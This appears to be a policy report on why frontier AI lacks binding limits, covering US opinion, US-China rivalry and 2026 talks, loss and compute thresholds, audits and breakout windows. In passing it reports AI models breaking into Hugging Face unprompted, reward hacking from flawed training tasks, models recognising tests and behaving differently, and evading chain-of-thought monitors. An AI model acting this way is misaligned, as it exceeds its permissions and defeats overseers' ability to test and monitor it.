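Most Americans support AI safety rules, which suggests that disagreement about the risks is not the main obstacle. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, and only 9% put speed first. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute that year, 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never developed. The institute campaigns for that position, so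 the Gallup result deserves more weight.

The public shares Karpf's distrust. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI themselves. Distrust of the companies is a reason to prefer a law to the Accord, so it better explains why people disagree over how to write a law than why there isn't one.

Polls like these measure whether people agree with a policy but not how important it is to them. A person can favour slower AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons, and for most of 2025 hardly any Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. Olson's theory predicts this combination of broad support and little pressure. It also predicts that an industry will do better in negotiations that few people follow than in highly visible votes.

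The voting record fits that prediction quite well. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a huge budget bill with a clause that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there. After the clause became notorious, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In California and New York, large majorities of legislators voted in public for AI rules that governors later vetoed or softened.

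None of these votes was about a cap on capabilities. Some senators who opposed the ten-year ban wanted to protect children or musicians, and a lawmaker who supports incident reports may well reject a limit on how fast AI is developed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) reported that there was no consensus on AI rules and that the president still opposed regulation. The disagreement blocking a law therefore seems to be mostly among people in power, whatever the public thinks.

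### Is this a failure of coordination?

The lack of limits is partly a coordination problem between the companies. Anthropic has asked for a law that would bind both it and its rivals, as one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but fears doing so alone. OpenAI says something similar, though its president has helped finance the campaign against state AI rules. Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers, so it has less reason to want any of them to slow down.

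President Trump doesn't want a limit on AI development, and Congress has not tried to overrule him. The companies' difficulty in trusting each other cannot explain the US government's inaction, because Trump's administration could have sponsored a joint limit and given it legal protection. When the heads of the leading American developers met with him on 29 September, they agreed to audits instead. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

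Officials who would accept a limit if China did the same face a coordination problem with Beijing. Officials who think the danger is exaggerated, or who trust companies to manage it, would decline a limit even if every rival had already accepted it, so better inspections or a well-drafted treaty would not change their minds.

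## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out an agreement?

The United States and China compete for military power, markets and influence, but so did the United States and the Soviet Union, and they still signed arms control treaties. Even so, American opponents of a limit on AI often argue that China would carry on developing it. Political scientists have three main explanations for why rival states turn down deals that would leave both better off. Each side may see the other's precautions as threats, each may worry that the other will gain more, or neither may be able to promise to keep the deal once the balance of power has changed. All three explanations apply to AI, though not to every kind of agreement.

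### When precautions look like threats

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, explains how two states that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race. One builds weapons to protect itself. The other can't be sure what the weapons are for, so it builds its own, and both are less safe than before. The problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. A state that can protect itself with fortifications need not frighten its neighbours, because fortifications are useless for invading anyone.

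AI has no obvious equivalent of a fortification. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's computers, and a foreign government can't tell from the outside which use the owner intends. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese officials could use the same argument to justify catching up.

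Accidents add to the danger. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Better communication would help without requiring either side to give up any capability.

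### When the other side gains more

Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states care about how the gains from a deal are divided as well as about their own gain, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. In his formula, a deal is worth V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much it cares about the difference. Suppose an agreement to slow AI development gives the United States a gain of 3 and China a gain of 6, because China gets time to catch up. The agreement is then worth 3 − 3k to the United States, which refuses it if k is greater than 1, even though both countries would gain.

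Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a state fears a rival's gains only if the rival could later use them against it, above all in a war. If war would be too damaging to be worth fighting, a state can let its rival gain more. For AI, this means that k, a state's sensitivity to its rival gaining more, depends on what a lead is good for. If being a few months ahead would let one country disarm the other, neither can safely fall behind. If a lead mainly means better products, a country would be foolish to refuse a good deal because its rival would gain more from it.

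A shared danger also makes the difference in gains matter less. Suppose the agreement would also prevent a disaster, adding 50 to each country's gain. The United States now gains 53 and China 56, so the United States refuses only if k exceeds about 17.7. An official who thinks disaster is unlikely will still focus mainly on China's larger gain.

The chip trade shows that governments will give up trade for relative advantage. Since October 2022 the United States has barred its companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China, even though Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in its financial year to January 2025. In November 2026, according to Bessent, the best chip China could buy under licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November, three days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions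 again. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

### When power is shifting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so destructive that some peaceful bargain would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour a bargain it made when it was weaker.

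Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 5. State A would win a fight today 70% of the time, so it expects 65 from fighting and B expects 25. Both would do better with a peaceful split that gives 68 to A and 32 to B. But if B will soon be strong enough to win 60% of the time, it will then expect 55 from a fight and will no longer accept 32, which leaves A with at most 45. Unless something can make B keep to the original split, A does better to fight now, while it still expects 65.

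China's dependence on foreign chips gives the United States some of this temporary leverage. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chip industry. Until China catches up, the United States can threaten to cut off its chip supply if it breaks an agreement. American officials have reason to doubt a Chinese promise that has to last longer than that.

Chinese buyers have reason to doubt American promises too. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, and three months later it reversed the decision. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as they tried to build up their own suppliers. If so, China is forgoing better chips now to avoid relying on a supply that the United States may cut off again.

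Elections also make an agreement harder. American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the 2026 talks.

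If AI takes over AI research, power could shift within months, and neither the United States nor China could credibly promise how it would use a sudden lead. Pacing AI development would slow that shift, which would make such promises easier to believe, but the two countries would still have to trust each other enough to agree to it.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments wanted different things from it. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political talks, while U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to groups outside any government's control.

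US and Chinese officials held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks in the United States (Chinese announcement in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that he hoped to discuss protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal.

Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. The two governments then announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

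On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions neither an understanding on military decisions nor an agreement to write rules.

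| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next round, as announced in September | By November | In November |
| AI in military decisions | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Not mentioned; AI must remain under human control |
| Joint safety rules | Both leaders agreed to set them | Not mentioned; more communication and coordination |
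| International rules | Dialogue must not become global governance | The United Nations should have a central role |

The difference in names is trivial, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The disagreement about international rules matters more. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Three days after the September summit ended, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman stressed the central role of the United Nations, Xinhua reported. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss rules that could apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

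Much of what they agreed remains vague. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By late November, neither had explained how the military understanding would work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out. The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not give a result for the dialogue round due in November or make clear whether officials held it as a separate session.

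Even so, the choice of subjects makes sense. The incident channel addresses the fear that accidents will be misread, and neither country falls behind by using it. Bessent likewise thought the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, had argued for practical cooperation of this kind in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). A cap on frontier models is much harder because it would directly affect who is ahead. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, but in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

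### The dispute over copied models

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce those answers. Developers often distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

Shortly before the May summit, Kratsios alleged in a memo that Chinese organisations were stealing American companies' most advanced AI in "industrial-scale" operations, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique when the two sides discussed it in July.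 An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

The dispute makes American officials less willing to trust a Chinese promise, but it also weakens the common argument that China would race ahead if American companies paused. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, slower progress in the United States would leave them with less to copy and slow them down to some extent too. But they could continue more easily on their own if distillation explains only a small part of their progress.

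### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

The Chinese government's 2017 AI development plan set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The American *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, calls for unchallenged global technological dominance. But leading in AI can mean several things, and a country might want the most productive factories without trying to build a machine that surpasses people at everything.

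China's main industrial programme, "AI Plus", published in August 2025, is largely about using AI. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's aim is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, also called for attention to the development of general AI.

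Chinese authorities also warn that people could lose control of AI. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

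The essay is good evidence that Party leaders take the subject seriously enough to let their journal publish it, but weaker evidence that they would accept a limit. American companies have warned of catastrophe for years while training stronger models, and Chinese officials can likewise believe in the danger and still want their own country to advance. Warnings about AI also help China argue for a larger United Nations role, which would give China more influence over the rules.

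Chinese developers would currently find it hard to win a race against American ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the large AI systems it catalogued, compared with 15% for China. The count is incomplete, partly because companies and governments keep some systems secret. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research.

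China has fewer chips than the United States, but its models are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. A seven-month lead limits how long the United States could pause before China caught up. A Chinese model that matched today's American ones seven months from now would be no less dangerous because of the delay.

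The public evidence therefore points more to a government that wants AI used throughout its economy, and companies that follow the frontier closely, than to a national crash programme for superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, but a large one would have to compete for the same scarce chips.

China's chip shortage affects which limits each side would favor. A cap on the size of training runs would at first restrict mainly American companies, because they have enough chips to exceed it. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American advantage, so China would have a strong reason to refuse it. An agreement would probably have to combine restrictions that hurt each side in different ways.

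### Does talk of a race help to create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. People who believe they are in a race are less willing to talk to the other side or spend time on safety, and they see rivals as enemies. They also warned that describing AI development this way could start a real race, which would tempt developers to cut corners and could leave the winner with too much power.

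The atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can drive weapons development. American scientists began work on the bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme by 1942, but the Americans went on to build theirs.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that American companies and politicians have nevertheless used the idea to resist regulation. Companies stand to gain from the idea of a race. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI cited competition from China when it asked the US government for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material.

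Chinese state media and commentators similarly claimed before the September summit that the Americans wanted to talk about AI because they feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. They also expected further American restrictions to drive Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

One reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and before most politicians had heard of a race to superintelligence. The two countries' armed forces were already preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. Friendlier language hasn't changed this. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke of a "very special relationship" with Xi, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

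Both sides of this argument can be right, because the rivalry is broader than the race to build superintelligence. The two countries can compete over chips and Taiwan for decades without either believing that whoever builds it first will win everything. That belief makes restraint look like surrender, and of all the beliefs behind the rivalry, it depends most on what people say about each other's plans. If each country would hold back provided the other did (an assurance game), correcting a false belief about the rival could be enough to stop the race. But if both would rather race whatever the other does, changing how people talk about each other's plans will achieve very little.

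### Could the threat of sabotage keep both sides back?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage could also restrain both states. They expect that a state which saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the rival's project rather than accept defeat. The sabotage could range from covert interference with the project's computers to, in the extreme, an attack on its data centres. Knowing this, neither state would try to gain such power. The three authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already largely exists.

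If they are right, the idea avoids the commitment problem, because neither state has to trust the other's promises. But Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under the AI version of deterrence, a state has to strike before the danger arrives, based on a forecast of what a rival's software will be able to do.

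Such forecasts will often be wrong. Suppose one in a hundred large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that a country's spies recognise 90% of the real bids but also raise a false alarm about 5% of the other projects. Only about 15% of their alarms will then be correct. Suppose also that a successful bid would do the country 100 units of harm, while sabotage, with the retaliation it might provoke, would do it 10. Ignoring an alarm would then do about 15 units of harm on average, so the country does better to sabotage the project after every alarm, even though about 85% of the projects it attacks will be ordinary ones. Better intelligence would reduce these mistakes, and supporters of the idea can point out that spies can probably learn a good deal from the thousands of people who work at AI companies. But a developer that expects an attack has a reason to hide its work or finish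 sooner.

Escalation is the other main worry. A government whose data centre was attacked might well retaliate against something other than a data centre, and there are no agreed limits on how far the exchange could go. Even a covert operation could go wrong, because training runs often fail from ordinary faults, and a developer that expected sabotage might blame a rival for a broken cooling system. Most attacks would not end the danger either, since the target could rebuild or continue with copies of its models elsewhere.

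Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states keep data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate. But to avoid attacks on ordinary projects, the two governments would also need some shared idea of which projects are unacceptable and a way to show that theirs are not among them. They would have to negotiate both, which is much of what agreeing on a limit involves.

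## Could a limit be measured, and cheating caught in time?

The parties to a limit on AI have to agree on what they are measuring. They also need to be able to verify that the others are keeping to the limit, and to do so fast enough to leave time for a response. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing publicly about the measurement, and each released figures that developers normally keep secret.

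### Predicting text as a measure of progress

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It gives every possible token a probability. If the model gave probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its pretraining loss is the average over text it has not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 3 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely tokens. News reports often give the loss and call it perplexity.

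*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 by November 2026. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.69 and 2.14, so the probability the models typically gave the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, whereas a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

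In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses on 22 November and argued for using them in shared safety standards. He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. For example, they might first need better chain-of-thought monitors than today's, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

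Loss has several advantages as a basis for limits. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike an ordinary test, stays informative once models can answer nearly every question. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they reward a model for good answers and completed tasks. It could therefore be an early sign that a model may have new abilities that no one has tested for yet.

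The first limit might have to come soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, and it expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

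But the recent rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

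Losses from different companies are not comparable yet, because they depend on the test text and on how each company divides text into tokens. OpenAI, for example, takes its test text from its own private code. The loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, therefore does not show that it is three times as good as Astra. A common limit would need a shared test text that no developer had trained on and a standard unit, such as loss per character.

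### Why Anthropic wants more than one number

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published the losses of Anthropic's own models in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one scale, originally developed by Epoch AI:

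| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Epoch AI gives o1 and o3 similar scores on its public index, so these results are not quirks of Anthropic's scoring. Epoch AI also found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

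A model with a lower loss can make less accurate predictions. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 60%, so its best guess is always correct. Another gives the right token 99% nine times out of ten and 10% the other time, when it confidently prefers a wrong one. The second model is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is 0.24, compared with 0.51 for the first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that perplexity can be a poor guide for choosing between models.

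Developers could also game a limit on loss. A company could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly towards a different goal, so that the loss looked worse but the finished product was just as good. The company would give up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on a broad set of ability tests is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. An auditor who knew what loss the company had forecast for a training run might spot some of these tricks, but would need access to some of the company's most closely guarded research.

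Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to misbehave to earn points. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported that flawed tasks had contributed to some of the company's recent incidents. In Anthropic's automated audits, models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 for misalignment, compared with 3.19 for the much smaller Haiku 5.5.

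Kaplan acknowledges that the audits are weak evidence. They covered only four models trained in similar ways, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that better pretraining lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, which leaves the monitors less to read. Kaplan agrees but expects the monitors to improve as well.

The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Pachocki also wanted other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the abilities of the finished model, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how closely people remain involved. A model could then trigger a review on any of these measures, though neither company has proposed the levels that would do so.

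### Limits on computing power and on tested abilities

Regulators already use computing power as a threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that, often far fewer. Better algorithms have made up the difference. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

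A fixed cap on computing power would therefore become looser every year. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a run within the cap could produce a model that would originally have needed nine times the cap. Anthropic has asked since June for US laws to use a threshold of 10²⁵, but regulators would have to keep lowering that too. For this reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus considers loss a better basis for pacing than computing power. However, computing power depends on physical chips that inspectors can count, and a developer knows roughly how much a run will use before starting it.

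Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they are becoming harder to build, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails half the time. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach a limit set at 40 hours, a normal working week, in about two months.

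Tests have two other weaknesses. A developer can only run them once the model exists, and by then the developer may already be using it or someone may have stolen it. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it, which matters especially when the test is meant to show whether the model evades its monitors.

### What inspectors could find out

Whatever the measure, outsiders need some way to check it. Each of the main methods answers a different question:

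| Method | Question it could answer | What it could miss | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | What can unreleased models do, and how does the company use them? | Work outside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it |
| Chip counts | How much computing power does a party have? | What the chips are doing, and undeclared chips | Feasible at declared sites |
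| Data-centre audits | How much of that power goes to building better models? | Mislabelled work and rented computers | Detailed plans, with known loopholes |
| Monitored training | Did a training run stay within its declared size and method? | Runs on unmonitored chips | Mostly research |

Embedded evaluators matter because the most capable models are often unreleased. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Someone who could test only released products would have missed it. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress undermines restraint, so among companies this is the most urgent gap in monitoring to close. But evaluators inside a company can't see a secret government project, and a rival government is unlikely to let them into one of its own.

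Counting chips is a better way to detect a large secret programme than a single secret training run. Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip of 2023, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 of them for 90 days, but a run of 10²⁵ would need only about 3,200, few enough to fit in an ordinary data centre. Satellite images can show new buildings and cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are computing. However, a developer also needs chips to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning, so a secret programme that kept up with the frontier would need many more chips than its biggest run.

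*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most detailed plan for audits. A company would log everything its chips do, classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. In one example, a company that is not pacing its development uses 66% of its computing power for capability research, while one that is pacing uses 20% and gives most of the rest to customers. The plan would limit research effort directly, regardless of changes in algorithms or test scores.

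The auditor could also examine a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company has declared harmless. If 10% of the computing power declared harmless went to forbidden research, and the auditor could recognise it, the sample would miss it only 4% of the time. If the share were 2%, the sample would miss it more than half the time. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies are under strong pressure to cheat, for instance by mislabelling work or using someone else's computers. They estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.

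Reinforcement learning makes audits harder because much of it involves a model answering questions or carrying out tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. To tell the two apart, an auditor may have to see the prompts and what the company did with the answers, but some customers' contracts forbid the company from keeping prompts or answers.

Monitoring the training itself would go further. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record samples of the weights being trained. Inspectors could then verify a training run by repeating only short stretches of it and comparing their results with the developer's. However, researchers have tried such methods mainly on small models, and inspectors would still have to find every large cluster of chips.

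### What an inspector should not see

Inspections can be technically possible but politically unacceptable. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a state has to reveal enough about its weapons to prove it is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to attack it. If proving compliance takes more openness than the state can safely allow, no level of inspection is acceptable, even when both sides would gain from having fewer weapons. They found this problem in the superpowers' Cold War rivalry, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the inspections of Iraq after 1991.

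For AI, the trade-off gets worse as inspections become more informative. A list of data centres shows how much computing power a country has, but also where to aim a missile or a cyberattack. Logs of individual jobs could expose military plans or new algorithms. An inspector with access to a model's weights could check its abilities thoroughly, but anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models using only the models' answers, so it is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors who can see much more.

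The countries could exempt military data centres, but then each would suspect the other of moving forbidden research there. It would be better to use equipment that both sides had examined and that reported only whether a group of chips had exceeded its permitted amount of training, without revealing the data or the model. Both governments would have to trust that the equipment had no hidden functions, and proving this is a serious technical problem.

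Companies face a milder version of the trade-off. They worry about trade secrets, but a court can punish an auditor who leaks them, while no court has comparable power over the United States and China.

### How long a secret advance would take

Inspectors can miss some violations, but they have to catch a breakout in time. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back, and the response window is the time the others have to respond before the advance becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates this window for a leading country and a follower six months behind.

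The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. In the main scenario, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower's final progress has to come mostly from its own research. It needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

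A simplified version, in which the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, shows why. If diffusion at first contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, the follower takes (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times its lag to catch a halted leader. That is roughly the lag itself when u is close to zero and about twice the lag when u is 3.9.

The leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe occurring anywhere then falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. An agreement is worth more because it allows a longer pause, and a joint pause of 24 months cuts the chance to 7%. But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country has built AI that surpasses human experts. If the other country continues until it has built such AI too, the chance is still 79% with a 24-month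 pause.

A partial slowdown by the leader alone can backfire. One rule in the model requires the leader's researchers to use AI models from several months earlier, a stronger form of Amodei's waiting period. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own work from 75% to 68%, but it raises the total risk from 80% to 87% if the follower keeps racing. Most of the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up.

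### Why the window shrinks

Under an agreement, both countries stop making their models more capable, so the gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The later the follower breaks the agreement, the faster it catches up, even though it starts equally far behind.

Gan gives each outcome a value for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2, a race 1.0, and waiting while the other side races 0.6. A country that tries to break out and gets caught in time ends up in a race. Countries therefore do better to comply if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. At 32%, trying to break out is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as mutual restraint. If inspectors have 12 months to catch a violation, they reach this chance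 when they take 31 months on average to find one. If they have less time, they must work faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
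| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

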